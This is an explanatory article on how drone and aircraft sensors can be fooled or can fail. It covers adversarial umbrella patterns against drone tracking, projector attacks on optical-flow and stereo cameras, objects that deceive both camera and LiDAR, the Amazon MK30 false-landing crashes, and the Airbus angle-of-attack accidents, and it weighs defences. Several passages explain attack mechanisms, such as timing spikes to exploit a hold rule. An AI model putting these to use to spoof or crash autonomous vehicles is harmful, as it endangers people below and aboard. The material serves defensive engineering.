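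Some drones already carry the sensors for such a check. The team's drone had an Intel RealSense D435i depth camera, but the tracking software used only its video. A drone can also estimate the range from its height and the angle of its camera. If it flies 4 m above the centre of the umbrella, the camera has to point about 24 degrees below the horizon for a target 10 m away, but only about 12 degrees for one 20 m away. A barometer can provide the height and the camera mount can measure the angle, although sloping ground makes the estimate less accurate. None of the defences that Xie and colleagues tested used an independent measurement of range.

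Without a second measurement, the software could limit how fast the range may change. If the box halves between two frames 0.05 seconds apart, the person appears to have moved 10 m at 200 m/s, which is impossible. But if the box takes seven seconds to halve, the apparent speed is 1.4 m/s, an ordinary walking pace. The drone would follow at that speed and be 5 m too close after about three and a half seconds. A slow drift can pass this limit, just as it can pass the gate on GNSS position.

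A rate limit also reacts to ordinary movement. Someone who crouches from 1.7 m to 0.9 m in half a second appears to move almost 9 m farther away, at 18 m/s. Rejecting that reading is correct because the calculated range is wrong, but the software then has to decide how long to keep rejecting. If it eventually resets its estimate to match the smaller box, as PX4 and ArduPilot may do with a rejected GNSS position, the limit only delays an attack that shrinks the box.

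### Earlier attacks on speed and depth

Researchers had steered drones by attacking their cameras long before *FlyTrap*. In *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016) attacked the optical-flow sensing of two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and the APM 2.5 ArduCopter, by changing what was in the camera's view. They also used simulations to measure how far an attacker could distort the optical-flow calculation.

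Optical flow only works if the ground is stationary. The University of Padua's lecture slides *Drones security and Privacy* explain that if the image of the ground shifts, the software registers this as drift by the drone. An attacker can exploit this by moving the image. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, describes an attack on a downward camera that used a laser and a projector.

Suppose a drone is hovering 2 m above a floor when a projected pattern starts moving east across the floor at 0.5 m/s. The software calculates that the drone is moving west at 0.5 m/s, so the autopilot flies east to compensate. Once the drone matches the pattern's speed, the image is still and the calculated speed is zero, so the drone keeps moving with the pattern.

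Outdoors, GNSS provides a second velocity measurement. A difference of 0.5 m/s would pass the ordinary gate, but a cumulative-sum test could detect it because it persists. Indoors, there is usually no GNSS, and the accelerometers measure only the short acceleration at the start, so the same projection is close to an attack on a standalone sensor.

Davidson and colleagues propose RANSAC as a defence. This algorithm repeatedly fits a motion to a small random sample of the data and keeps the motion that fits most of the data. If 70 tracked points lie on the real floor and 30 in the projected pattern, RANSAC discards the 30. They also describe a weighted version that they consider more robust. Both versions work only if the real points outweigh the false ones. Optical-flow software selects features that are easy to track, so a sharp pattern projected onto a plain floor might supply most of the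 points.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, attacked the stereo cameras that many drones use to avoid obstacles. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images. The software finds matching points and calculates their depth z:

z = f × b / disparity

Here f is the focal length, b is the distance between the lenses, and the disparity is the difference between the two positions. The attackers shone one projector mainly into the left lens and another mainly into the right. The software matched the two bright spots as if they were a single object. If the projectors are a distance d apart, the larger disparity gives a false depth:

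false depth = true distance of the projectors × b / (b + d)

With lenses 0.12 m apart and projectors 1 m apart, a light source 4 m away makes a false obstacle appear at 0.43 m. The team also used reflections inside the lens to create false objects, and they could place obstacles closer or further away than the projectors.

On a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, the attack created false depths from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m in daylight. The drone braked for the false obstacle even while the pilot pushed the stick forward, because obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot. When the drone was tracking a person, two strong flashlights about 7 m away made it drift off its path. The attack could fail if the drone flew fast or high, or if ambient light exceeded about 4,000 lux, a small fraction of direct sunlight.

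Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a second way of measuring depth would help. A RealSense D415 camera projects an infrared pattern onto the scene, calculates depth from the way surfaces distort it, and merges this with the stereo result. The false obstacle remained in every test, probably because light from the attack's projectors washed out the infrared pattern. The same light would then have disabled one measurement and falsified the other. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the attack could fail against a system that also uses LiDAR, but they did not test one.

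### Why navigation sensors cannot check a label

These attacks falsify quantities with units, such as metres or metres per second. Each can have a second measurement even if a particular drone lacks one. A label such as "person" or "landing pad" is different:

| What the camera supplies | Possible second measurement | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Range to a person | Laser rangefinder; radar; height and camera angle | The sensor has to point at the same object |
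| Distance to an obstacle | LiDAR; ultrasonic sensor; radar | Strong light may affect several optical sensors |
| Speed over the ground | GNSS velocity | Often unavailable indoors |
| Height above a landing marker of known size | Downward rangefinder; barometer | The barometer needs the height of the ground |
| What an object is | None among the navigation sensors | Another perception sensor also has to interpret the object |

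The innovation test cannot check the label, because the filter's state describes the aircraft and contains nothing about the identity of an object on the ground. The filter therefore cannot predict a label or calculate an innovation for it.

More sensors of the same sort would not change this. Suppose a perception model has to decide whether a vehicle below is a bus or a truck. In terms of probability, the navigation readings could change the odds only through this ratio:

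new odds of a bus = old odds × P(readings if bus) / P(readings if truck)

The GNSS position, acceleration and air pressure at the drone are the same whichever vehicle is below. These readings therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 and do not change the odds of it being one vehicle rather than another. Every test ratio can stay below 0.3 while the camera's label is wrong. Sheeting around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, intended to confuse image recognition, also changes how the tanks look but not any navigation reading.

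Navigation data can help indirectly when the software also has a map or a measured range. A "landing pad" label is doubtful if GNSS puts the aircraft over the middle of a lake. With a range, the software can calculate an object's real size. A box 85 pixels high at 10 m contains something only 0.85 m tall, which is too short for a standing adult.

Such checks rule out absurd labels but not well-chosen false ones. A life-size picture of a person has the right height, and an attacker can put a false landing pad where a real one might be. An attack with a picture does not need much expertise. In tests on recorded video, Xie and colleagues digitally placed small photographs of the tracked person on the umbrella. Averaged over a range of success criteria, the photographs worked in 36% of frames, compared with 54% for the progressive patterns. With an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar place, the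 rates fell to 13% for the photographs and 34% for the patterns.

### One object that deceives a camera and a LiDAR

Adding a second perception sensor seems the natural remedy, and developers of self-driving cars have taken this approach furthest. LiDAR measures shape rather than colour. A LiDAR pointed at one of the printed umbrellas would measure a dome about a metre wide at its true distance, largely regardless of the pattern. It would likewise measure a flat adversarial picture of a landing pad as flat ground.

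Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested the assumption behind this remedy, that an attacker cannot deceive all the sensors at the same time. They designed objects that an autonomous road vehicle combining camera and LiDAR data would fail to detect. An object's shape determines both where laser pulses reflect and how light and shadow fall in the camera image, so a single object can cause errors in both sensors without any interference with their electronics.

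Designing such an object is harder than designing a printed pattern. The usual method makes many small changes and calculates how each affects the perception model's output. Parts of the camera and LiDAR processing do not allow that calculation directly, so Cao and colleagues developed a workaround. They report that their attack worked from different vehicle positions and against other fusion algorithms. They also 3D-printed objects and recorded them with real cameras and LiDAR.

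Some fusion methods have a further weakness because they compare the sensors' detections only within the camera image. They project an object detected by LiDAR into the image and measure how much it overlaps the camera's bounding box. The projection discards range, so an object 1.7 m tall at 20 m has the same image height as one 0.85 m tall at 10 m, and either would match the same camera box. Checking for overlap in the image is therefore weaker than checking that the detections agree in three dimensions.

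*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on road-vehicle perception, published between 2019 and 2025, and identifies 20 attack methods. Most of the studies covered attacks on a single sensor, and few examined sensor fusion. The review describes work on objects that interfere with LiDAR, camera and radar together, and on false LiDAR data that stays consistent with the camera image. It also finds too few real-world tests and no defences that properly account for consistency between sensors.

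Khan and colleagues also demonstrate, only in simulation, that an infrared laser and LiDAR spoofing can together create a phantom object. The evidence therefore supports the claim that an attacker can deceive a fused system, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this would succeed on the road.

The evidence is even weaker for aircraft. Khan and colleagues deliberately left out drones because their sensors and software differ too much from those of cars. The physical argument still applies, because an object has the same shape whether a car or a drone observes it, but the success rates do not carry over, since a drone looks down at objects from changing heights and angles.

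LiDAR also captures less detail at greater distances. At 30 m, a LiDAR with a resolution of 0.2 degrees has a spacing of about 10 cm between points. A person viewed from above, with an area of 0.15 m², would return only about 14 points, compared with well over 200 for the front of a car at the same distance. With so few points, the LiDAR could confirm that something is there but would help little in identifying it.

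Many drones have no other sensor that measures the same thing as the camera. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues described LiDAR and radar as too bulky and expensive to be popular on drones. Larger delivery drones may carry LiDAR, but it can be wrong even without an attacker. In 2024, a LiDAR fault gave Amazon's MK30 drones a false reading of the ground.

### Comparing images over time

A drone with only one camera can still compare its images over time. Xie and colleagues tested three defences that do this, all designed for other vision systems. PercepGuard checks how the tracking box moves and changes shape over ten frames, and raises an alarm if the pattern doesn't match a pedestrian's. It flagged 0.7% of normal tracking and 61% of the basic umbrella attacks. When the team redesigned the umbrella patterns so that the false box kept human proportions, PercepGuard flagged 2.8% of the attacks.

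VOGUES compares the tracking box with the outputs of a separate object detector and a model that estimates human poses. It raised alarms for 89% of the basic attacks and 52% of the redesigned ones. An ordinary umbrella also caused alarms 66% of the time, so Xie and colleagues argue that a usable version would have to tolerate umbrellas and would then miss the attack. However, an operator might still find the alarms useful if it is acceptable for the drone to stop approaching whenever someone opens an umbrella.

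The third defence, VisionGuard, looks for abrupt changes in the drone's motion. In simulation, it raised no alarm during the attack at any tested setting, even at settings where normal tracking triggered one. A drone tracking a person who walks away should approach smoothly, so its motion during the attack gives little reason for suspicion.

None of these methods adds an independent sensor, and an attacker who controls the pattern can try to satisfy all of them. The drone's own movement offers a stronger test. Suppose the box is half the correct height, so the software calculates 20 m for an umbrella at 10 m. If the drone flies 2 m closer, the box should grow from 85 to 94 pixels if the target is stationary and 20 m away. Instead, it grows to 106 pixels, which corresponds to 16 m. Either the person has walked 2 m towards the drone or the original range was wrong. If the person seems to approach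 each time the drone moves closer, it becomes more likely that the range was wrong.

A progressive pattern could also defeat this test. If the box goes from 50% to 44% of the correct height during the approach, it reaches exactly the expected 94 pixels. An attacker would have to match the fraction to the distance quite precisely. Xie and colleagues designed their pattern to make the fraction fall, but not to match the distance in this way.

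The drone could also change its viewpoint. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, the patterns still worked when the umbrella's direction was off by about 10 degrees, but became much less effective at 30 degrees. A drone 10 m away would have to fly about 5 m around the target to change the angle by 30 degrees. This would work better against a pattern painted on a roof than against a person, who can turn the umbrella to follow the drone.

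### Adding heat or radar, and waiting for agreement

A thermal camera would force the attacker to imitate heat as well as colour. An umbrella at air temperature that hides a warm person should not look like a standing human in the thermal image, which would then conflict with the camera's label. Radar measures range and speed directly and works in fog and rain, although Khan and colleagues note that its resolution is lower than a camera's or LiDAR's. Radar would expose the false range in the umbrella attack and measure a speed near zero for a person who appears in the video to be walking away.

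Xie and colleagues tested neither thermal cameras nor radar, so these are predictions from physics. A heated decoy might match the expected thermal image, and radar can confirm that an object is present without establishing what it is. Adding these sensors makes the attack harder because the attacker has to build an object that is convincing in several modalities from every angle the drone may use, but it does not provide the guarantee that a true range measurement gives against a false range.

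Designers can also prevent any single sensor from triggering a dangerous action, but it is hard to decide which action is dangerous. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each independently miss 1% of obstacles and report a false obstacle 1% of the time. If the drone stops when either detects an obstacle, it misses 0.01% of obstacles but stops unnecessarily about 2% of the time. If it stops only when both detect one, these rates are reversed.

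An attacker who controls one sensor can exploit either rule. Under the first, false depth like that in *DoubleStar* can halt the drone whenever the attacker likes. Under the second, hiding an obstacle from the camera is enough to make the drone fly into it, even though the LiDAR detects it. Zhou and colleagues expect many systems to follow the first rule because it prioritizes safety, and warn that attacks that create false obstacles could therefore still work when other sensors disagree.

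A drone that follows a person loses some video footage if it stops too far away, but it can crash if it comes too close. The software could therefore let the camera alone stop the drone, but require a second range measurement before the drone moves any closer. Landing is a harder case because the drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts. A delivery drone that cannot confirm its landing pad needs either enough charge to fly to another site or a person who can look at the image and decide.

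## Amazon's MK30 drones, 2024: a false reading of the ground

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones fell to the ground at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, after their software stopped the propellers in mid-air. The cause was a fault rather than an attack. False LiDAR readings had reportedly led the software to register each drone as already landed.

The drones were MK30s, a model Amazon had put into delivery service in Texas and Arizona the month before. An MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, flies to the customer like an aeroplane and drops the package from about 13 feet (4 m). It lands only at its base, except in a contingency, according to ESA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025).

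### The evidence about the crashes

Most of the detail comes from Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped a package at a mock house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 m), the software cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, it did the same on the second drone, 183 feet (56 m) above the taxiway. Without air resistance, a fall from 66 m would take 3.7 seconds and end at about 36 m/s.

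The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, gave the probable cause of one crash as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. The finding, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, does not mention LiDAR or rain. The NTSB also told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down", as quoted in DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025).

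Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their LiDAR sensors more easily confused by it. A LiDAR calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, so a raindrop close to the sensor can reflect light before the ground does. Software that accepts weaker reflections would register more of these drops. DroneDJ describes the update as increasing the sensors' sensitivity, which fits this mechanism but does not confirm it.

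Accounts differ on whether it was raining. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The NTSB record lists visual conditions, but this doesn't rule out rain, since a pilot can often fly by sight in light rain. The dispute is about what triggered the false readings, and settling it would not explain why the software acted on them.

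Dust may also have caused false readings. Amazon paused its deliveries on 17 January 2025, and GeekWire quotes a spokesperson saying the December incident was "not the primary reason". In a later account of its testing, Amazon says dust in Arizona could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, give the drone a wrong position relative to the ground. The company says this never caused a safety issue. It does not name the sensor, but if it was the LiDAR, dust and rain could have caused the same error by reflecting the laser.

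### Two sensors out of three

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, also had a LiDAR, along with two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushed in when the aircraft landed. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27's software confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed.

Amazon's engineers removed the switches from the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, but suggests that they may have wanted to reduce cost and weight. Another possible reason is that Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens but gave up that aim for the MK30.

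If this description of the MK27 is right, its logic should have prevented both crashes. Nothing presses on the switches at 66 m, so they would have outvoted the LiDAR two to one. Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the missing sensors might have prevented them.

Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the report "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now used multiple sensor inputs so that an errant LiDAR reading could not cause an accident. She declined to explain how these systems work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* that on 12 March 2025 it approved a test plan covering numerous software updates, including some to altitude sensing.

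Amazon is right that the older design was not safer in every way. According to FAA records cited in Drone News Africa's *Amazon suspends delivery trials after drones crash* (2025), three Amazon drones crashed after sudden power loss in 2022, before the MK30 entered service. But Kudrna's general objection does not explain how one false LiDAR reading could have passed a two-out-of-three vote. The remedy she describes also addresses the weakness Bloomberg identified, a reliance on LiDAR alone. The main reason for caution is that the description of the MK27's voting rule comes from a single anonymous source.

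An earlier accident, also caused by a fault rather than an attacker, shows that squat switches do not help if the software combines them with other signals in the wrong way. In June 2019, an experimental air taxi built by Aurora Flight Sciences crashed at Manassas, Virginia, with no one on board. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* explains that the aircraft's software switched to ground mode if either the squat switches closed or the accelerometers registered a spike. Airframe vibration produced such a spike during an automatic landing, and the software reduced all eight lift motors to idle. The aircraft had a radar altimeter, but in that test configuration the software did not use it to detect the ground.

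| Aircraft | What the software needed to conclude that it had landed | Effect of one false signal in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon MK27, as reported | Any two of the LiDAR and two squat switches | None |
| Amazon MK30 in December 2024, as reported | A LiDAR reading | The propellers stop |
| Aurora air taxi | Closed squat switches or an acceleration spike | The lift motors go to idle |

Suppose each signal falsely indicates that the drone is on the ground on one flight in 10,000, independently of the others. A design that relies on one signal shuts down in the air on one flight in 10,000. A design that accepts either of two signals does so twice as often. If two out of three signals have to agree, the rate falls to about three flights in 100 million, or 3 × (1/10,000)².

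The last figure is too optimistic for the MK27, because a common cause such as mud or a wiring fault might close both switches at once and outvote a correct LiDAR. If that happened on one flight in a million, it would cause over 30 times as many false landings as the calculation predicts. A second LiDAR on the MK30 would probably have failed along with the first, since LiDARs on two drones reportedly failed within four minutes of each other.

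### Comparing the LiDAR with other measurements of height

A limit on how fast the measured height could change could have rejected the false reading without a second sensor. If the LiDAR took a reading every tenth of a second (an illustrative rate, not a figure for the MK30), a change from 66 m to zero between two readings would imply a descent at 660 m/s, about twice the speed of sound. A hovering drone that loses all its lift falls only 5 cm in the first tenth of a second.

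The measured distance also drops suddenly when a drone flies over the edge of a roof, but a reading of zero at a height of 66 m would require an object touching the underside of the drone.

Like other rate limits, this one would miss a gradual error and only delay the acceptance of a persistent one. Software that allows 10 m/s of change since the last accepted reading would accept a reading of zero after 6.6 seconds. Public accounts do not establish whether the MK30's readings jumped or fell gradually, so it is uncertain whether a rate limit alone would have prevented either crash.

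A barometer or GNSS receiver could have exposed the error in both cases. The first drone was returning to a pad whose elevation Amazon could have measured in advance, so the software could have calculated the drone's height above the pad from either sensor. If the barometer's error has a standard deviation of 2 m and the gate is 5 standard deviations, the limit is 10 m. A 66 m disagreement then gives a test ratio of 66² / 10², or about 44. With GNSS height and a standard deviation of 1.5 m, the ratio is about 77. For the second drone, at 56 m, the barometer ratio would be about 31. These figures assume that the MK30 carried both sensors and that the software compared their readings directly with the LiDAR's before the false value could affect a fused height estimate.

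This check would be much less useful near the ground, because a barometer can show that a drone is clearly airborne but cannot confirm touchdown. With a limit of 10 m, the check could not reject a false landing at 9 m, and a fall from there would end at about 13 m/s. The check is also less useful in a contingency landing, where the software may not know the elevation of the ground. A squat switch works in both situations because it responds to contact rather than height.

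### Why stopping the motors needs stronger evidence

When a bad GNSS reading shifts a drone's position estimate, later readings can usually correct it. But stopping the motors at 66 m cannot in practice be undone, because the drone has under four seconds to detect the mistake, restart six propellers and stop the fall.

The software should therefore be much more certain before it stops the motors than before it corrects a position. Let p be the probability that the drone is on the ground, C_air the cost of stopping the motors in flight, and C_ground the cost of leaving them running a little longer after a landing. Stopping is the better choice only if its expected cost is lower:

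(1 − p) × C_air < p × C_ground

Rearranging gives the required certainty:

p > C_air / (C_air + C_ground)

If stopping the motors in flight is 10,000 times as harmful as running them for another second on the ground, p has to exceed 99.99%. For a small position correction, accepting a bad reading and rejecting a good one might do about the same harm, so p only has to exceed 50%. The same LiDAR reading could therefore be good enough to adjust the height estimate but far too weak to justify stopping the motors.

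Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At that scale, a false shutdown on one flight in a million would cause 500 crashes a year. Flight tests alone could not rule out such a rate. Amazon had completed 5,166 MK30 test flights by early 2025. Even if none had ended in a false shutdown, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in 1,700. Designers therefore have to get most of their assurance from the shutdown logic, by designing it so that a false shutdown would require several independent sensors to be wrong at once.

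Leaving the motors running is also risky, particularly on the MK30, whose propellers are more exposed than the MK27's. In a test in February 2025, an MK30 hit a cart while descending and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed, according to the NTSB report reproduced by Adam Report (2025). The NTSB does not attribute the climb to a failure to detect the ground, but the accident shows that a drone can still be dangerous after landing if its motors can produce lift.

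Software can reduce both risks by lowering the thrust in steps. Suppose it first cuts the thrust to 10% below the level needed to hover. In the air, the accelerometers' vertical reading falls from 9.8 to 8.8 m/s². After half a second the drone has dropped about 12 cm and is descending at 0.5 m/s, so the software can still restore full thrust. On the ground, the reading stays at 9.8 m/s² because the ground supports the rest of the weight. This test needs neither the LiDAR nor a squat switch, though gusts and vibration would make the result less clear. It also works only if nobody overrides it, as the crew of a Watchkeeper, a British Army drone, did with that aircraft's landing logic.

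### What an attacker could have achieved

If the reported logic is right, an attacker able to falsify the MK30's LiDAR reading could have destroyed the drone with a single brief indication that it was on the ground. The White Sands team, by contrast, had to keep its false GPS signals consistent with the helicopter's movements. The MK30's attacker could have made the drone fall on whatever was below, but would not have controlled its route.

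If the landing logic uses only the LiDAR, an attacker has to falsify only that sensor's readings, however many other height sensors are on board. Under the MK27's reported rule, the attacker would also have had to close a squat switch while the aircraft was flying.

Public accounts do not specify when during a flight the landing logic could stop the motors. If it could do so only during a landing sequence, an attacker would have had to act near Amazon's base or during a contingency landing. If it was active throughout the flight, the drone would have been vulnerable anywhere on its route, including over houses and roads.

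## Two Airbus accidents in which the checks accepted wrong data

A vote among three sensors might have saved the two MK30s, but software can also accept false data when it has three sensors. In October and November 2008, the flight control computers of two Airbus airliners relied on false readings of the same quantity, although each aircraft had three sensors measuring it. One airliner pitched down abruptly in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The other stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven on board.

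Both aircraft had pilots, and both accidents involved sensor faults with no attacker. The accidents are relevant to autonomous aircraft because certified software selected which sensor readings to use, and flight recorders preserved much of the data behind those selections. On these aircraft, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and can override the pilot to keep the aircraft within safe limits.

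The false readings were of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A small vane on the fuselage lines up with the airflow, and the sensor measures the vane's position. If the angle gets too large, the airflow over the wing breaks up and the aircraft stalls, losing much of its lift. The software prevents this by lowering the nose when the measured angle gets too large.

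### Qantas Flight 72: a second spike at the wrong moment

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet (11,300 m). It had three air data inertial reference units, each connected to its own angle-of-attack sensor. Unit 1 began to send intermittent false values, or spikes, while units 2 and 3 worked normally for the whole flight, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

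The flight control computers processed the angle of attack in four steps:

1. They compared the values from the three units.
2. If all three were valid and consistent, they used the average of values 1 and 2.
3. If value 1 or 2 differed significantly from the other two, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they went back to current data.

This worked for a single short spike, which was over before the computers looked at current data again. ATSB found that it could not manage several spikes from one unit that were 1.2 seconds apart. With illustrative numbers, the sequence looks like this:

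| Time after the first spike begins | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (average of 1 and 2) |
| 0 s | 50° | 2° | 2° | 2° (remembered) |
| 0.6 s | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (remembered) |
| 1.2 s | 50° | 2° | 2° | 26° (average of 1 and 2) |

An A330 normally flies at angles of attack between 1° and 10°, so 26° would look like a deep stall. Values 2 and 3 were correct at that moment and agreed with each other, so the computers had enough data to reject the spike, but the time rule allowed it into the average.

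The computers may average sensors 1 and 2 because these sit on opposite sides of the fuselage, so some of the error probably cancels when the aircraft flies slightly sideways. The hold has to end because the real angle can change within seconds. If the computers kept using 2° while the aircraft slowed towards a stall, they would never lower the nose. PX4 and ArduPilot reset to a rejected GNSS position for a similar reason.

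The computers commanded the nose down for less than two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and the forces threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

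### Two minutes of unused evidence

Unit 1 had been sending false data for two minutes before the nose dropped, but the autopilot disconnected two seconds after the false data began. The ATSB lists disagreement between the units as one of the conditions that disconnect the autopilot. The captain also did his own plausibility check. The airspeed and altitude on his display were fluctuating, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by those instead.

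Unit 1 had an inertial half, which measured motion and attitude, and an air data half, which handled airspeed and angle of attack. During the failure, the inertial half marked its output as invalid, but the air data half kept sending spikes marked as valid. The flight control computers kept using them, even though both halves shared a processor.

Airbus treated the halves separately because in most cases one could keep working after the other failed. Discarding both after every inertial fault would waste good air data. But software could apply a stricter test to the air data once the inertial half of the same unit has failed, for example by using that data only while it agrees with data from the other two units.

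Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests all missed the problem during development in 1991 and 1992. The ATSB concludes that these processes did not fully consider frequent spikes from one unit. A test with one spike, or with two spikes at most other intervals, would have passed. The ATSB also identified two other flights on which the same kind of failure did not cause an upset, one of them on the same aircraft in 2006.

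Airbus later redesigned the algorithm. According to the ATSB's *Angle of attack processing algorithm*, incorrect data from any one of the three units no longer affects it. This solves the Qantas problem but does not cover cases in which two of the three units supply incorrect data.

### XL Airways Germany Flight 888T: two frozen sensors

Seven weeks later, on 27 November 2008, two sensors gave wrong readings on an Airbus A320 flying from Perpignan in southern France. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the crew was checking its systems in flight. The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, published its final report as *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010). Albright reproduces the report's narrative and findings in a case study for pilots.

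Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze at about 32,000 feet. The vanes stuck at 4.2° and 3.8°, close to the correct angle for cruise. The crew received no warning of the blockage, and the aircraft flew on for about 40 minutes without any obvious problem.

The crew then decided to check the stall protections. In this check, the pilot lets the aircraft slow down and waits for the software to intervene. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the software should stop trimming the nose up, retract the speed brakes if they are out, apply full thrust, and finally hold the angle of attack below the stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. Airbus's programme places this check at about 14,000 feet, but the crew improvised it at about 3,000 feet.

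None of the protections activated. As the aircraft slowed, its real angle of attack rose, but sensors 1 and 2 stayed near 4°. Sensor 3 still worked and triggered a stall warning at 99 knots. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by two BEA investigators, states that the matching values had disabled the protections. It does not say whether the computers rejected sensor 3 or gave it no influence. The outcome would be the same either way, because two readings of 4° outvote a correct reading of 20°.

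The missing protection also made recovery harder. The software kept trimming the nose up as the aircraft slowed, until the horizontal stabiliser on the tail reached its limit. When the stall warning sounded, the captain added thrust and pushed the stick forward. The thrust raised the nose further, and the stick could not counter the stabiliser's nose-up effect. He did not use the manual trim wheel, and he reduced thrust only briefly. The nose rose to 57° above the horizon, and the aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning.

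During those violent movements, the three airspeed readings diverged. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the software treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and switched to direct law, a mode with no automatic trim or stall protection. Earlier in the flight, the software had accepted two false readings because they agreed.

The frozen sensors alone would probably not have caused the crash. The crew lacked training for such flights, chose a low altitude and did not state the minimum speeds beforehand. But they were deliberately relying on software that could no longer detect the danger.

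### What the aircraft could have compared

The stuck sensors also corrupted the limits on the pilots' speed displays. A simplified model shows how. In steady level flight, lift equals weight, and lift is roughly proportional to the angle of attack α times the square of the speed V. The speed at which α would reach its limit is therefore:

limit speed = V × √(α / α_limit)

When the sensors work correctly, α rises as V falls, so the calculated speed limit stays the same. If α is stuck at 4° and the limit angle is 16°, the formula always gives half the current speed, which is 80 knots at 160 knots and 50 at 100. Because the calculated limit falls with the airspeed, the aircraft can never slow down to it. Albright's case study describes this effect, with displayed limits that were too low and directly proportional to the airspeed.

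The same relationship allowed a useful check. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, while another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. With α stuck, a slowdown from 160 to 120 knots would reduce the first estimate to 56% of its earlier value, ignoring the effect of the flaps. The two weights did diverge, and the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but nobody noticed it. The message also described only a symptom, so a pilot who read it might have suspected a typing error in the weight before suspecting ice in two sensors.

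The angle of attack calculated from pitch and flight path can also be compared with the vane readings. With the wings level and the air not rising or sinking, the angle of attack equals the pitch angle minus the flight path angle. When the stall warning sounded, the aircraft's pitch was 18.6°, and it had lost 30 feet in the previous seven seconds, which corresponds to a path about 1.4° below the horizontal. Its angle of attack was therefore about 20°. The vane readings need a correction for the airflow around the fuselage, but this is unlikely to explain the 16° gap between them and the calculated angle.

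Using 20° as the true value in the XL case, and the illustrative spike in the Qantas case, different rules give these results:

| Rule | Qantas (readings 50°, 2°, 2°; true angle 2°) | XL (readings about 4°, 4°, 20°; true angle about 20°) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of sensors 1 and 2 | 26° | 4° |
| Median of all three | 2° | 4° |
| Highest of the three | 50° | 20° |
| Pitch minus flight-path angle | About 2° | About 20° |

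The median would have been enough for the Qantas flight but useless for the XL flight. Taking the highest value would have revealed the XL stall, but it would have made the Qantas aircraft's computers react to every large spike. Only the comparison with attitude and flight path works in both columns, because those are measured without the vanes. This comparison also has errors, since at 100 knots, air rising at 5 m/s changes the real angle of attack by more than 5° without an immediate change in pitch or flight path. Software could still use it to reject a reading that is wrong by 16°.

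The stall warnings show why one rule may not suit every action. On the XL flight, sensor 3 alone could trigger the warning, and the warning was correct. On the Qantas flight, repeated false stall warnings distracted the crew but did not move the aircraft. An automatic pitch-down, like stopping the MK30's motors, needs stronger evidence than a warning does.

### If an attacker chose the pattern

The Qantas accident was the only known pitch-down of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The ATSB judged this rate acceptable under the certification rules for an effect of that severity. The rate is meaningful for random faults, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker who knew the rule and could inject spikes would produce the same result.

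Suppose a fault produces half-second spikes at random, about once every ten seconds. The chance that one is present when a hold ends is about 5%, so a spike would get through about once every 20 holds on average. An attacker who knows the hold lasts 1.2 seconds needs two well-timed spikes. On an open-source autopilot, the attacker can read such time limits in the code.

Checking the value again at the end of the hold would stop this attack, but if each new spike restarts the hold, an attacker can keep the computers on an old value indefinitely, and the stall protection then works from stale data. Permanently discarding a sensor after several spikes prevents this indefinite hold but lets the attacker remove healthy sensors one at a time. A better response to a single bad sensor is to switch immediately to the two that agree. This needs no remembered value, but it makes the software depend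 more heavily on those two being right.

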